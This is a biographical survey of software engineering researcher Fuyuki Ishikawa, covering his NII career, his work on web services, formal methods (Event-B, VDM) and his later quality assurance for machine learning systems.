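# Fuyuki Ishikawa: a career from service computing and formal methods to machine learning engineering

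## Education, posts and professional offices

Fuyuki Ishikawa (石川冬樹) is a software engineering researcher and a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. Ishikawa develops ways to test, verify and repair software whose failure could do harm, especially automated driving systems and systems that use machine learning. According to *Web Site of Fuyuki Ishikawa & Ishikawa Lab*, the current focus is the dependability of machine learning systems and of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment such as a car. Ishikawa also helped to organise the field in Japan through a learned society's group on machine learning systems engineering (MLSE) and a consortium on quality assurance for AI products (QA4AI). Ishikawa first worked on web services and formal methods, and turned towards machine learning from about 2018.

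NII is Japan's national research institute for informatics, which its guide (NII, 2024) describes as covering computer science and its borders with the humanities, social sciences and life sciences. According to its annual report, *2024 年度 国立情報学研究所年報* (2025), the government created NII in April 2000 from an older centre for academic information, and it had 149 staff in March 2025. It also runs shared services, including SINET, a network connecting more than 1,000 Japanese universities and research institutions. NII is not a university, which explains some of the double job titles below.

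### The field in outline

Ishikawa (2024), in *研究紹介*, a short introduction for general readers, describes software engineering as everything that goes into building software systems, assuring their quality, and operating and maintaining them. That includes working out which functions would be worth having, how a team communicates, and what the job will cost. Ishikawa himself works on quality, which covers testing, verification and debugging.

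Testing means running a system and checking that it behaves as expected. Ishikawa finds two difficulties in this, choosing which of countless possible runs to try and deciding what "as expected" means. Formal methods describe a system in mathematics, so that an engineer can prove a statement about every case instead of trying some of them. Ishikawa's example of an ordinary requirement is that if the customer eats in, the program charges 10% tax. A tester would ring up a few meals and check the totals, while a formal proof would show that the program follows the rule for any order the till could receive. But a proof covers only what the mathematical description covers, and Ishikawa adds that such techniques must stay tied to what people actually want and what can happen in the real world.

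In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a set of examples, so the model's behaviour depends on those numbers and not on a rule that someone wrote. Engineers use machine learning or optimisation when they cannot fully specify the desired behaviour, such as everything a self-driving car ought to do. This causes problems for the older techniques of testing and proof, because both lack a complete statement of correct behaviour to check against. Ishikawa calls this shared problem "uncertainty" (不確かさ), and most of the later research is about getting useful assurance despite it.

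Ishikawa separates this work, software engineering *for* AI, from the use of AI as a tool *in* software engineering. For the second purpose, Ishikawa favours evolutionary computation. An engineer defines a score, such as how close a test brings a simulated car to a collision, and the algorithm tries many candidates and keeps varying the better ones to raise the score. Unlike machine learning, this method doesn't need a large stock of past data. Ishikawa adds that people still have to understand the results and feed their judgement back in. In Ishikawa's view, a developer who lets one AI check another, and trusts the result because both are impressive, has not met the responsibility that comes with selling a product.

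### Degrees from the University of Tokyo

Ishikawa studied computer science at the University of Tokyo. The Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering Lab's *Awards* list, which also includes publications, gives three theses, each dated February. The undergraduate thesis, from 2002, is *Web Search System based on Multi-Agent Framework*; an agent here is a program that acts with some independence and cooperates with others. The master's thesis of 2004, *Web Services Integration by Mobile Agents*, covers web services, which are functions that one program offers to others over a network, and agents that move between machines as they run. The doctoral thesis of 2007, *Agreement-based Cooperative Mobility in Service-Oriented Computing*, is about how moving programs can cooperate on the basis of explicit agreements.

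Ishikawa's degree is Doctor of Information Science and Technology (博士(情報理工学)), according to the profile *石川 冬樹* on researchmap, a national database of researchers. In 2008 the journal of the Information Processing Society of Japan published a one-page notice of the thesis in a series for doctoral work that the society's research groups recommend.

Shinichi Honiden, a software engineer who spent the first part of his career at Toshiba, is the obvious candidate for Ishikawa's doctoral supervisor, but this is not certain. He was a professor at NII from 2000 and at Ishikawa's graduate school in Tokyo from 2001, according to *世界をリードするソフトウェア・エンジニア像とは*, an interview from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency. He is also an author on every paper that the Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering Lab lists for Ishikawa between 2004 and the doctorate, usually with Nobukazu Yoshioka and often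 with Yasuyuki Tahara. This is consistent with Honiden being the supervisor, but it establishes only that he was a close co-author. The two were still publishing together in 2021.

### Posts at NII

Ishikawa joined NII straight after the doctorate and has stayed there. *ISHIKAWA Fuyuki*, an entry in NII's KAKEN database of Japan's public research grants, lists Ishikawa as assistant professor (助教) from 2007 and associate professor (准教授) from 2012. The database takes these affiliations from grant records and gives them by year, so it does not show the month of the 2012 promotion. It also lists no affiliation for 2011, probably because of the grant records rather than a gap in employment.

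In 2017 Ishikawa moved, at the same rank, from the Digital Content and Media Sciences research division to Information Systems Architecture Science, which suited his work better. NII lists software engineering, dependable systems and cyber-physical systems among the new division's subjects, while it describes the old one as working on language, images, databases and social media.

Ishikawa was promoted to full professor between December 2025 and June 2026. The researchmap profile, last updated on 2 December, still listed Ishikawa as associate professor, and its newest talks date from November 2025. By June 2026, Ishikawa's own site said "Professor". April 2026, when the Japanese fiscal year began, is a reasonable guess for the date of the promotion.

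Ishikawa is also a professor at Sokendai, the Graduate University for Advanced Studies, whose informatics programme is run by NII. This title comes with teaching doctoral students at NII, and it rose from associate to full professor along with the main post. Ishikawa is also a visiting associate professor at the University of Electro-Communications, a national university in Tokyo.

Ishikawa was also director, apparently the last, of NII's GRACE Center (Center for Global Research in Advanced Software Science and Engineering). NII set it up in January 2008 with Honiden as its head. Honiden wrote in *GRACEセンター* that the centre was needed because Japan had too little basic research on the safety of very large software systems, there was a gap between research and software development in companies, and too few engineers understood the science. The centre formed international research partnerships,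 ran joint projects with companies and had a training arm that included the Top SE programme for working engineers. It also held one to three free seminars a month.

NII named Ishikawa director of its GRACE centre in 2024. It seems to have closed the centre in the spring of 2025, ending the directorship rather than appointing a successor. NII's annual report counts 17 research centres in March 2025, including GRACE, while its guide published that May, *2025 要覧* (2025), counts 16. The mid-2026 list in NII's *Directory of Faculty and Staff* contains the same centres except GRACE. The laboratory's site still gave Ishikawa the title into the second half of 2025, but that entry looks out of date.

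The NII entry in KAKEN lists 16 grant-funded projects, eight of them led by Ishikawa. The first, in 2007, was for a tool to check that contracts agree with one another when an application combines several network services. A grant for 2012 and 2013 turned to modelling laws and the ways people interpret them. From 2014 the grants中 covered stepwise refinement, a way of adding detail to a mathematical model without losing what the engineer has already proved. The grant for 2021 to 2024 was for machine learning, and for tracing the links between what people require of such a system and how it works inside. Ishikawa also had two larger roles outside KAKEN, both listed among the selected projects of the Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering Lab. He led the "Engineerable AI" project (eAI) and headed a group in the Metamathematics for Systems Design project (ERATO MMSD) under the NII computer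 scientist Ichiro Hasuo.

### Conference and editorial offices

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where a committee of peers reviews full papers and rejects many of them, so the organisers have some say in what a field reads. Ishikawa's record at NII lists more than thirty organising roles between 2006 and 2026. The first was student volunteer co-chair at a software engineering conference, the year before Ishikawa's doctorate, and the latest are two general chair positions.

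In 2026 Ishikawa was general chair of both FM, the International Symposium on Formal Methods, and ABZ, a conference on rigorous state-based methods, after sharing the ABZ post in 2025. A general chair is responsible for the whole event, including the venue, the budget and the choice of the other organisers. Ishikawa's most senior conference posts came from formal methods, even though by 2026 Ishikawa had spent most of a decade on machine learning.

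Ishikawa was programme co-chair of ICECCS 2024, a conference on the engineering of complex computer systems, and edited its proceedings with Guangdong Bai, Yamine Ait-Ameur and George Papadopoulos. A programme chair recruits reviewers, divides the submissions among them, leads the decisions and sees the proceedings into print. A track chair does the same job for one subject within a larger conference. In 2020 and 2021, Ishikawa co-chaired the search-based software engineering track at GECCO, the main conference Ishikawa attends on evolutionary computation. Search-based software engineering uses optimisation algorithms to look for good tests, designs or repairs.

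Ishikawa has co-organised eight Shonan Meetings, which are hosted by NII. At each meeting, a small group of researchers from around the world stays together to discuss a single problem, without competing for places in a proceedings. The organisers choose the problem and the guests. The subjects of Ishikawa's meetings follow his research fairly closely. They include trustworthy cyber-physical systems in 2014, software engineering for machine learning in October 2019, and, in November 2025, the engineering of trustworthy foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI products.

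Ishikawa sat on the programme committee of ICSOC, the conference on service-oriented computing, every year from 2014 to 2024, continuing long after service composition had stopped being Ishikawa's main line of research. Ishikawa served for similar periods on the committees of workshops on VDM, a formal specification language, and of conferences on modelling and on AI testing. The Asia-Pacific Symposium on Internetware gave Ishikawa a distinguished reviewer award in July 2024.

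Ishikawa's editorial work has mostly been on books. Ishikawa and Alexander Romanovsky of Newcastle University, who co-organised the 2014 Shonan Meeting, edited *Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), which has nearly the same title as the meeting. Ishikawa also edited *Enablers for Smart Cities* (2016) with three others and *Safety Assurance under Uncertainties* (2025) with Hasuo, and co-wrote six chapters of the 2025 book.

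### Awards in 2020 and 2024

Most of Ishikawa's prizes are best-paper awards, but two recognise more than a single paper. On 6 March 2020 the Information Processing Society of Japan and the IEEE Computer Society, an international professional body, announced that Ishikawa had won their joint award for young computer researchers. NII's *石川 冬樹准教授(アーキテクチャ科学研究系)がIPSJ/IEEE-CS Young Computer Researcher Awardを受賞* (2020) gives the work as "Research on Intelligence-driven Engineering of Dependable Smart Systems". This broad wording fits Ishikawa's description elsewhere of using search and learning algorithms to help make smart systems dependable.

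The other came in April 2024, when Japan's Minister of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology gave Hasuo, Ishikawa and Shin-ya Katsumata a joint Commendation for Science and Technology in the research category. NII counted it among the institute's major prizes of the year. The Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering Lab lists the category and the three winners but not the research. In 2021 all three co-wrote a study that used logic to decide where in a system's architecture to focus testing, and another on making a controller's specification robust to sensor errors. Both fit the aim of Hasuo's ERATO project, which was to extend formal methods from software to physical systems, so the commendation was most likely for that project and not for any separate achievement of Ishikawa's.

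## Early research: web services and formal methods

### Programs that move, and their agreements

In the early 2000s, software companies were settling on standard ways for one program to use another over a network. One of these standards, BPEL (Business Process Execution Language), is used to combine several web services into a new one. An engineer writes down which services to call, in what order, and what to do with the results, and a program called an engine follows these instructions. The engine usually stays on one computer and exchanges messages with the services. This works badly over a weak wireless connection, especially if the messages contain pictures or video. Ishikawa's doctoral research started from this problem.

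*Mobile Agent System for Web Services Integration in Pervasive Networks*, by Ishikawa, Yoshioka, Yasuyuki Tahara and Shinichi Honiden, proposed in 2004 that the engine running a process should move to the data. In their example, a process asks two shops' services for data, analyses each reply and sends the user a combined result. An ordinary engine would pull all the raw data across the network. Their engine is a mobile agent, a program that can stop on one computer and resume from the same point on another. It moves to the first shop's computer with the analysis program and only has to send back the result. It also copies itself to deal with the second shop at the same time.

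The engineer writes the rules for moving and copying separately from the BPEL instructions, so a company could test the service on a single machine first and add the movement rules later, or change them when the network changes, without changing the BPEL instructions. The rules also cover failure. An agent that can't reach a computer can keep trying for a set time, try another computer, or give up and call the service remotely.

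Moving an agent isn't always worthwhile, since the agent itself has to cross the network. Ishikawa and colleagues write that the benefit depends on factors such as the amount of data, the bandwidth and the number of other clients. They built a prototype but left its experiments out of the paper as too basic, and they deferred guidance on when to use each kind of movement. The case for separating the two descriptions is good, but the paper includes no measurements of how much time an agent saves. A journal article the next year, *A framework for synthesis of web services and mobile agents*, gave the movement rules a precise meaning in Mobile Ambients, a mathematical model of processes that move.

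Agreements apply when several agents travel together. *Agent Synthesis* (Ishikawa, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2005) uses a model in which one agent can enter another and go wherever its "parent" goes. In the paper's example, an agent holding a video takes in an agent holding an advertisement. The video's owner may want all requests for the advertisement to go through the video agent, so the video agent's developer sets a condition that blocks direct messages to and from the advertisement agent. The advertisement agent's developer sets whether it accepts such a block. The software joins the two agents only if the conditions match, and then enforces the agreement.

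By 2007 Ishikawa was stating such agreements in Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true at a given time from the events so far. A fact remains true from the event that starts it until an event that ends it. For a contract between a customer C and a provider P, two typical rules are:

Terminates(invoke(C, P, pay), obliged(C, P, pay), t)

Initiates(invoke(C, P, pay), permitted(C, P, op), t)

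In words, when C pays P at time t, C's obligation to pay ends and C gains permission to use the operation "op". With enough such rules, one can ask whether any sequence of events leads to a contradiction, such as an agent being both required and forbidden to move. Ishikawa, Yoshioka and Honiden did this for groups of moving agents in *Agreements and Policies in Cooperative Mobile Agents* (2007). They proved that the inconsistencies they had defined can't occur in their model, though the proof doesn't cover other kinds of conflict. They implemented the model on an existing agent framework, Freedia. A developer only has to state each agent's requirements and constraints, and the model handles reaching and enforcing the agreement.

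Ishikawa published little on mobile agents after this but continued to study agreements. The first grants at NII were for research on keeping service contracts consistent. For example, an application's contract with its customers might guarantee more storage than its provider has agreed to supply. Checking the contracts once isn't enough, because the application may switch providers while running. The engineer has to decide in advance which contracts the application may accept, so that no later switch creates a contradiction.

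### Choosing services by quality

If many providers offer the same function, an application also needs a way to choose among them. An application with five tasks and 20 candidate services for each has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible combinations, which a computer could check one by one. With 60 tasks there are about 10⁷⁸ combinations, too many for a computer to check this way.

The quality of a combination depends on how its services are arranged. *Applying QoS-Aware Service Selection on Functionally Diverse Services* (Wagner, Ishikawa and Honiden, 2012) sets out the usual way to calculate quality of service (QoS). The combination's price is the sum of the services' prices. Its response time is the sum of their response times if they run one after another, or that of the slowest service if they run in parallel. Its availability is the product of theirs, so three services in sequence that are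 each available 99% of the time are all available about 97% of the time (0.99³). Before combining these values, the program converts each service's qualities to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. After combining them, it multiplies each combined quality by a weight the user chooses and adds the results into a single score. A combination that breaks a hard limit, such as a maximum total price, scores zero.

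Researchers commonly search for a good combination of services with a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary computation. Each candidate is a list with one service per task, and the algorithm varies the lists by mixing pairs of them and changing some entries at random. It usually finds a good combination but isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

Florian Wagner, then at the University of Tokyo, worked with Ishikawa and Honiden on a problem with most of these algorithms, which treat all the candidates for a task as interchangeable. In practice, one service may need an extra input or return data in a form that the next service can't read. These mismatches rule out many combinations and make the search harder, because the valid combinations are scattered and a small change to one often produces something that can't run. Wagner and colleagues therefore grouped services by what they can connect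 to. When the genetic algorithm produced a combination in which two services couldn't connect, their program searched these groups for a compatible replacement.

Repairs take computing time, so they also tested how often to make them. Their test applications had 10 to 60 tasks with 20 services each, and the program repaired an invalid list with a probability of 33%, 66% or 100%. They found that 33% was a good compromise between the quality of the result and the running time. They assigned the services' qualities largely at random, so the results are evidence about the algorithm but not much evidence about the services companies were selling.

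Adrian Klein, also at the University of Tokyo, studied network delay. A provider can say how long its service takes to compute an answer, but the user also waits for the network. For a user in Tokyo, a service in Tokyo that needs 60 milliseconds to compute an answer can respond sooner than one in Frankfurt that needs 20. The network also makes the choices depend on each other, since the Frankfurt service becomes more attractive if the next service in the sequence is in Frankfurt too. A program that gives each service one fixed response time can't account for this.

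In *SanGA* (2014), Klein, Ishikawa and Honiden handled the two delays separately. Their network model estimates the delay between any two services, or between a service and a user. A genetic algorithm then uses these estimates to choose the combination, and adjusts itself during the search to balance delay against the other qualities. They report that, under realistic network conditions, the algorithm found combinations with much lower delay than existing methods did, and otherwise equal quality.

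Wagner also worked with Ishikawa and Honiden on services that fail. An application that uses 60 services in sequence, each available 99% of the time, works only 55% of the time. The usual approach was to choose the best combination of services first and look for replacements when one failed. According to *Towards robust service compositions in the context of functionally diverse services* (2012), this hides the cost of repairs from the person making the choice. Wagner, Ishikawa and Honiden instead selected a group of services for each task, with enough backups, and included the possible repair costs in the original plan. The user could then decide how much to pay for lower risk.

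One backup of the same quality would raise each task's availability from 99% to 99.99%, and the 60-task application's from 55% to about 99%. But this assumes the two services fail independently, which they don't if they share a data centre or a network connection. The journal version, *Robust Service Compositions with Functional and Location Diversity* (2013), therefore spread the backups over different locations and showed the user where they were.

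The ten selected publications on the Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering Lab's website include SanGA and the journal article on backups. They also include two papers with Quanwang Wu on similar problems in cloud computing. One is about scheduling work to meet a deadline at the lowest cost, and the other is about packing virtual machines onto fewer physical machines to save energy.

Some of the services Ishikawa studied control physical devices. A 2009 paper modelled physical interaction in spaces full of networked devices, and a 2015 paper covered detecting conflicts between applications in a smart home. Ishikawa also led the Japanese side's platform work in ClouT, a joint European and Japanese project on cloud services for cities. Ishikawa edited the book *Enablers for Smart Cities* (2016) with Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, Laurent Hérault and Hideyuki Tokuda. It contains a chapter by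 Ishikawa and Honiden on verifying and configuring applications of this kind.

### Event-B and the order of refinement

Event-B is the formal method that appears most often in Ishikawa's work. An Event-B model consists of variables, events that change them, and invariants, which are statements that must always be true. A bridge that can safely hold d cars makes a small example. The variable n is the number of cars on the bridge, a whole number that starts at 0, and the invariant is n ≤ d. There are two events:

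enter: when n < d, then n := n + 1

leave: when n > 0, then n := n − 1

The condition after "when" is called a guard, and the event can happen only if its guard is true. For each event, the engineer has to prove that if the invariant is true before the event, it is true afterwards. For "enter", this proof obligation is:

if n ≤ d and n < d, then n + 1 ≤ d

This is true because n and d are whole numbers. Without the guard it would be false, since a full bridge (n = d) would then have d + 1 cars. The proof covers every sequence of arrivals and departures and every value of d.

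Refinement adds detail. Suppose the engineer now wants to distinguish a eastbound cars from b westbound ones. The new model replaces n with a and b, and an extra invariant, n = a + b, links it to the old one. "Enter" becomes two events, and the eastbound one is:

enter_east: when a + b < d, then a := a + 1

The engineer has to show that this event can happen only when the old "enter" could, and that it has the same effect on the total. Both follow from n = a + b, so the limit of d cars still holds in the new model and doesn't need to be proved again. The engineer could then make the bridge single-lane by requiring that a or b is always zero and letting eastbound cars enter only when b = 0.

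These proofs cover only safety. A model in which no car can ever drive onto the bridge would pass all of them, so the engineer has to state and prove separately that traffic can move.

In a real project, choosing the steps is difficult. An engineer who introduces five features one at a time can choose among 120 orders. Some orders spread the proofs evenly, while others put most of the difficulty in a single step. The title of Ishikawa's 2014 to 2016 grant in NII's database names both parts of the problem, "complexity distribution" and "consistency assurance" in stepwise refinement.

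Tsutomu Kobayashi became Ishikawa's most regular co-author on this subject. In a 2016 paper, the two of them and Honiden applied refactoring to the sequence of refinement steps in a finished Event-B model. Programmers refactor code by reorganising it without changing what it does. A longer version of the paper, *Consistency-Preserving Refactoring of Refinement Structures in Event-B Models*, followed in 2019. It is the only paper on formal methods among the ten selected publications of the Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering Lab.

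The bridge example shows why reorganising the steps can break proofs. Suppose an engineer wants a simpler model with only the eastbound cars, perhaps to reuse it elsewhere, and plans to add the westbound cars in a later step. The simpler model can't use the guard a + b < d because it has no b. If the engineer deletes the guard, the proof that a ≤ d is lost. The model needs a new guard that uses only a, and a < d is enough to prove that a + 1 ≤ d. The new guard also follows from the original one, because b can't be negative, so the full model is still a valid refinement of the simpler one. Finding such a condition is easy with two variables, but in a large model an engineer may have to find many, each depending on proofs that someone else wrote.

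A 2018 paper by Kobayashi and Ishikawa, which won a best-paper award at the ICFEM conference on formal engineering methods, analysed strategies for planning the steps in superposition refinement. In this kind of refinement, each step keeps the existing variables and adds new ones, as when b is added to a model containing a. Ishikawa also worked with Shinnosuke Saruwatari, Kobayashi and Honiden on tracing how statements in one step relate to those in the next, and on finding which parts of a model a change affects. Both matter for maintenance, because a company that changes its requirements needs to know which proofs to redo.

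Other work applied Event-B to particular systems. Between 2019 and 2021, Ishikawa and Kobayashi published a series of papers with Paulius Stankaitis, Alexander Romanovsky and others on railway signalling, including a protocol for reserving sections of track. Another paper, led by Guillaume Dupont, won the best-paper award at ICFEM 2020. It built approximation into its proofs about hybrid systems, which combine the separate steps of a program with quantities that change continuously, such as speed. Ishikawa and Kobayashi later used Event-B for autonomous vehicles.

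### VDM and teaching engineers

Ishikawa's other main formal method was VDM, the Vienna Development Method. A VDM specification describes data and operations, with a precondition and a postcondition for each operation. For the bridge, the operation "enter" would have the precondition n < d and the postcondition that n has increased by one. Whoever uses the operation is responsible for meeting the precondition. Engineers can run many VDM specifications like programs, so they can test a design and find mistakes before writing the product's code. Running a specification is less demanding than doing Event-B's proofs, but it gives only the assurance of testing.

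A correct specification is also of limited use if the code doesn't follow it, and much of Ishikawa's work on VDM was about this problem. The Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering Lab's list includes a 2009 paper with Yumiko Murakami on the difficulty of reusing a specification's test cases on the finished program, and a 2011 paper on translating between Java and VDM++, the object-oriented version of VDM, so that an engineer can trace each part in both directions. In 2015 Ishikawa published case studies on combining VDM with test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. A 2017 paper with Tomoyuki Myojin is about generating test procedures from formal specifications.

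Ishikawa also taught formal methods to working engineers in Top SE, the NII training programme. Engineers are a hard audience because they have to learn a new notation and write a model, and with Event-B also complete the proofs, before they have any code to show their managers. The benefit comes later, in faults avoided. Two papers from 2009 describe experience from the programme. One, with Kenji Taguchi and Honiden, is about how the engineers learn and investigate VDM. The other, with Yoshioka as an additional author, is about the problems they take on after learning formal methods. This later work seems a better test of a course for industry, as an engineer may do well in class and then find no use for the method at work.

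In 2015 Ishikawa, Yoshioka and Yoshinori Tanabe looked back on ten years of the programme in *Keys and Roles of Formal Methods Education for Industry*, which won the best-paper award at a workshop on teaching formal methods. They returned to the subject in a chapter of *Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016), which Ishikawa edited with Romanovsky. The two had been organising meetings on Event-B and dependable systems since 2012, and a later one, with Thierry Lecomte, was on bringing advanced formal methods into industrial use.

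Ishikawa doesn't seem to have expected most companies to adopt a formal method in full. Ishikawa led a project for Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency on the "partial and gradual" application of formal specification and test generation, which the Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering Lab lists among its selected projects. The project aimed to support teams that start from code and develop it in small steps. Such a team can specify the part of a system where a fault would do the most damage and test the rest in the ordinary way, though it then has no proof about the whole system.

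## The turn to machine learning engineering

### Software without a written rule

Engineers can program a till to charge 10% tax on meals eaten in because they can write down the rule. They use machine learning for tasks such as telling a pedestrian from a lamp post, where nobody can write a rule that works for every picture. In the September 2018 issue of *NII Today*, the institute's magazine, Ishikawa told Keiichi Murayama of the Nikkei newspaper that this was a change from deduction to induction. Engineers used to turn rules into a program, but now they supplied examples and had no direct control over the resulting rules.

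Ishikawa and Yoshioka set out four consequences on a poster for NII's 2018 open house. A learned system can always make mistakes. Engineers can't deduce how it will behave and can find out only by trying it. They also struggle to explain why it gave a particular output. Companies often use learned systems for problems with no clearly defined right answer, such as what to recommend to a customer.

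These properties make two ordinary testing practices less reliable. Testers normally compare each output with the expected one, but they cannot do this if nobody knows what to expect, and a learned system with a coding mistake may still give outputs that look reasonable. Testers also save work by treating similar inputs as one case. If the till taxes a 500-yen meal correctly, there is little point in trying a 510-yen meal. But a trained network can give different answers for two very similar pictures.

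Ishikawa and Yoshioka's example of a technique that still works is metamorphic testing. The tester makes a change T to an input x, chosen so that its effect M on the output is predictable, and checks whether the system f satisfies:

f(T(x)) = M(f(x))

Suppose T mirrors a street photo. If the system found a pedestrian on the left of the original, it should find one on the right of the mirrored photo. The tester can run thousands of these checks without knowing the right answer for any photo. However, a system that overlooks the pedestrian in both photos also passes, so the technique detects inconsistency but can miss plain errors.

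For companies, the difficulties with machine learning start with the contract. A customer who wants a tax program or a staff database can agree with the developer in advance on what it should do and what it is worth, but the developer of a machine learning system doesn't know what accuracy is possible until the system exists. Many companies therefore began with a trial project, or proof of concept (PoC). Ishikawa told Murayama that "PoC poverty" (PoC貧乏) was now common, with developers stuck in trials that led to no product. A customer can always object that the accuracy is too low, since no learned system is always right, and a system that does well on trial data may do badly on real data.

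As a remedy, Ishikawa proposed that engineers combine learned components with conventional ones and use written rules to ensure safety where it matters most. He also thought that customers and the public had to accept that no learned system is 100% accurate. Otherwise, an accident with a self-driving car could lead to excessive backlash and regulation.

Shin Nakajima, another NII professor, was more cautious in the same issue. He wanted companies to start with applications where mistakes do little harm, and to use machine learning only to support human decisions when lives are at stake. He thought leaving driving entirely to AI was too risky, and he wanted an independent body to certify AI systems. Ishikawa put more weight on good engineering and public agreement about the remaining risk.

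### MLSE, QA4AI and QAML

Ishikawa helped set up MLSE, a special interest group of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology, so that engineers could discuss these problems. The group held a large symposium in May 2018, and Ishikawa was chair of the group by September. He described the work as facilitation, which meant holding study sessions, introducing research from abroad and arranging special issues of magazines.

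Yoshioka, who helped run the group, wrote in *NII Today* that more than 70% of the participants came from companies. He valued this because companies had been moving away from software engineering research, and academics who don't meet developers can work on problems that nobody has. Masashi Sugiyama, the head of RIKEN's AI research centre, attended a meeting and was struck by the participants' enthusiasm. His centre had few software engineering researchers, and he thought that people who design algorithms need engineers to show them what goes wrong in use.

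Ishikawa, Yoshioka and six others also organised a first international workshop on the subject in 2018, according to the Trustworthy & Smart Software Engineering Lab. In 2022 Kodansha published a textbook, *機械学習工学* ("Machine Learning Engineering"), which Ishikawa edited and partly wrote with the computer scientist Hiroshi Maruyama. Hironori Washizaki of Waseda University was among the other contributors.

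QA4AI, the consortium on quality assurance for AI products, was also active by 2018, with the more specific aim of writing guidelines and making recommendations to society. 中島, 中谷 and 滝澤 (2022), in *AIの品質保証*, describe it as a voluntary effort centred on industry, which suggests that it had several founders. Ishikawa and Yoshioka listed it among their activities on the 2018 poster. Ishikawa contributed most clearly as an author, co-writing the 2020 papers on its guideline and, with Hideto Ogawa and Yasuharu Nishi, a seven-page overview, *QA4AI Guideline for Quality Assurance of AI Systems* (2022). Ogawa, who works at Hitachi, was vice-chair of QA4AI's steering committee in October 2023.

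The research project QAML complemented these groups by developing new techniques. The Japan Science and Technology Agency selected it for funding in fiscal 2018. Yoshioka led the project and Ishikawa led its testing and verification team. According to the project's 2019 poster, it had 18 members from 12 companies and 16 from six academic organisations. The members wanted to combine the logical methods of software engineering with the statistical methods of machine learning.

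Ishikawa's team worked on a weakness of the usual accuracy score, which can rise even as a model gets worse on some kinds of input. In the poster's example, adding artificially varied training data raises a model's overall accuracy from 78% to 82%, but also changes and enlarges the areas in which it does badly. To illustrate with invented numbers, a test set might contain 900 clear pictures and 100 foggy ones. The old model gets 710 clear and 70 foggy pictures right, which is 78% overall. The new one gets 765 and 55 right, which is 82%, but its accuracy in fog falls from 70% to 55%. The team therefore recorded attributes such as weather or the colour of a car for each picture, and compared the accuracy for each attribute with what the product required.

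Another part of QAML dealt with requirements. The researchers proposed starting with a service that is low in risk and easy to learn, then extending it in stages. A vehicle, for example, would operate first in a factory, then on a company's grounds and finally on public roads.

### The 2018 survey of engineers

Ishikawa and Yoshioka also asked engineers what they found difficult. In June and July 2018 they ran an online questionnaire, which they advertised through MLSE, other research societies, social media and mailing lists for data scientists. They received 278 valid answers and published the results in May 2019 as *How do Engineers Perceive Difficulties in Engineering of Machine-Learning Systems?* Of the respondents, 31% worked in manufacturing, 23% in software companies and 23% in information services. By occupation, 34% did research and development, 26% developed software and only 2%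 worked in quality management or assurance.

The respondents judged eight activities, including agreeing with customers on what to build, managing training data, testing and debugging. For each one, they could answer that existing ideas hardly worked any more, that the ideas still applied but the tools were immature, that usable special methods already existed, that the old methods were enough, or that they didn't know. More than 40% answered that existing approaches don't work for quality assurance, according to Kuwajima and Ishikawa's *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2019).

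Another question was about which qualities had mattered in the respondents' projects, and which would matter in future ones:

| Quality | Past projects | Future projects |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing or explainable outputs | 71.0% | 64.7% |
| Coping with varied inputs | 37.6% | 39.0% |
| Attractive, interesting or varied outputs | 29.0% | 32.0% |
| Long-term maintenance and changing conditions | 27.3% | 43.9% |
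| Safety | 16.3% | 26.4% |
| Security | 11.4% | 23.0% |
| Privacy | 10.2% | 17.5% |

Safety, the subject of much of Ishikawa's later research, came fifth for past projects. This may be because many commercial uses of machine learning, such as forecasting sales, can't injure anyone. Maintenance had the largest expected increase, perhaps because many systems were still trials and had not yet needed it.

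The percentages aren't a reliable estimate for Japanese engineers as a whole. Ishikawa and Yoshioka recruited many respondents through groups that already saw machine learning as an engineering problem, and very few respondents were quality specialists. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) adds that the survey found overall trends without examining each difficulty in depth. QAML examined some of the difficulties more closely in February 2019 by interviewing two companies that built machine learning systems and two that used them. Each company judged data and models in its own way, and they lacked common guidance on how to do this and on what to hand over to the people who would maintain a system.

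### A safety argument that stays open

Manufacturers often justify a safety-critical product with a safety argument. They start with a claim, such as "this car recognises pedestrians reliably", divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. The argument works only if the smaller claims together establish the large one. In a September 2018 workshop paper, *Continuous Argument Engineering*, Ishikawa and Yutaka Matsuno addressed cases in which engineers can't be sure of this.

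The QAML poster illustrates their proposal with image recognition. An engineer claims that the system is reliable even where it is weak, and divides this into claims about particular weaknesses, such as foggy pictures. But the engineer found those weaknesses by experiment, so there may be others, and the list can change when the team retrains the model or the surroundings change.

Ishikawa and Matsuno therefore leave this part of the argument open and add a claim that the team continually checks whether the list is still adequate. The team supports this claim with new experiments and data from the system in use. If the data show failures when the sun is low, for instance, the team has to add a claim about low sun and find evidence for it.

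The advantage is that everyone can see where the argument is incomplete, whereas the same gap may go unnoticed in a safety argument that a company writes once, before release. But the proposal can't guarantee that a team will discover a weakness before it hurts someone. It depends on monitoring that catches near misses, and on someone being willing to restrict or withdraw a product when the evidence no longer supports the claim.

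### What SQuaRE couldn't measure

Companies also need ways to measure quality, and many use ISO/IEC 25000, an international series of standards known as SQuaRE. It divides quality into characteristics such as reliability and maintainability, divides those further, and provides formulas for measuring them. Hiroshi Kuwajima, of the car-parts maker Denso and the Tokyo Institute of Technology, and Ishikawa went through the measures to find the ones that fail for machine learning.

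Many of the formulas are based on counts. "Functional completeness", for example, compares the number of missing functions with the number specified. This is easy to calculate for a till that lacks two of its 50 specified functions, but a pedestrian detector has one very large function that works some of the time. Kuwajima and Ishikawa suggest dividing the data into parts that make sense to an expert, for instance by type of pedestrian and weather, and treating each part as a function.

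The choice of data also matters. They compare collecting training data to designing the system, collecting test data to setting its requirements, and collecting operational data to studying its actual use, so a company that counts successes in the wrong set measures the wrong thing. Because a model may recognise one child in the rain and miss the next, they want each measure to indicate its uncertainty.

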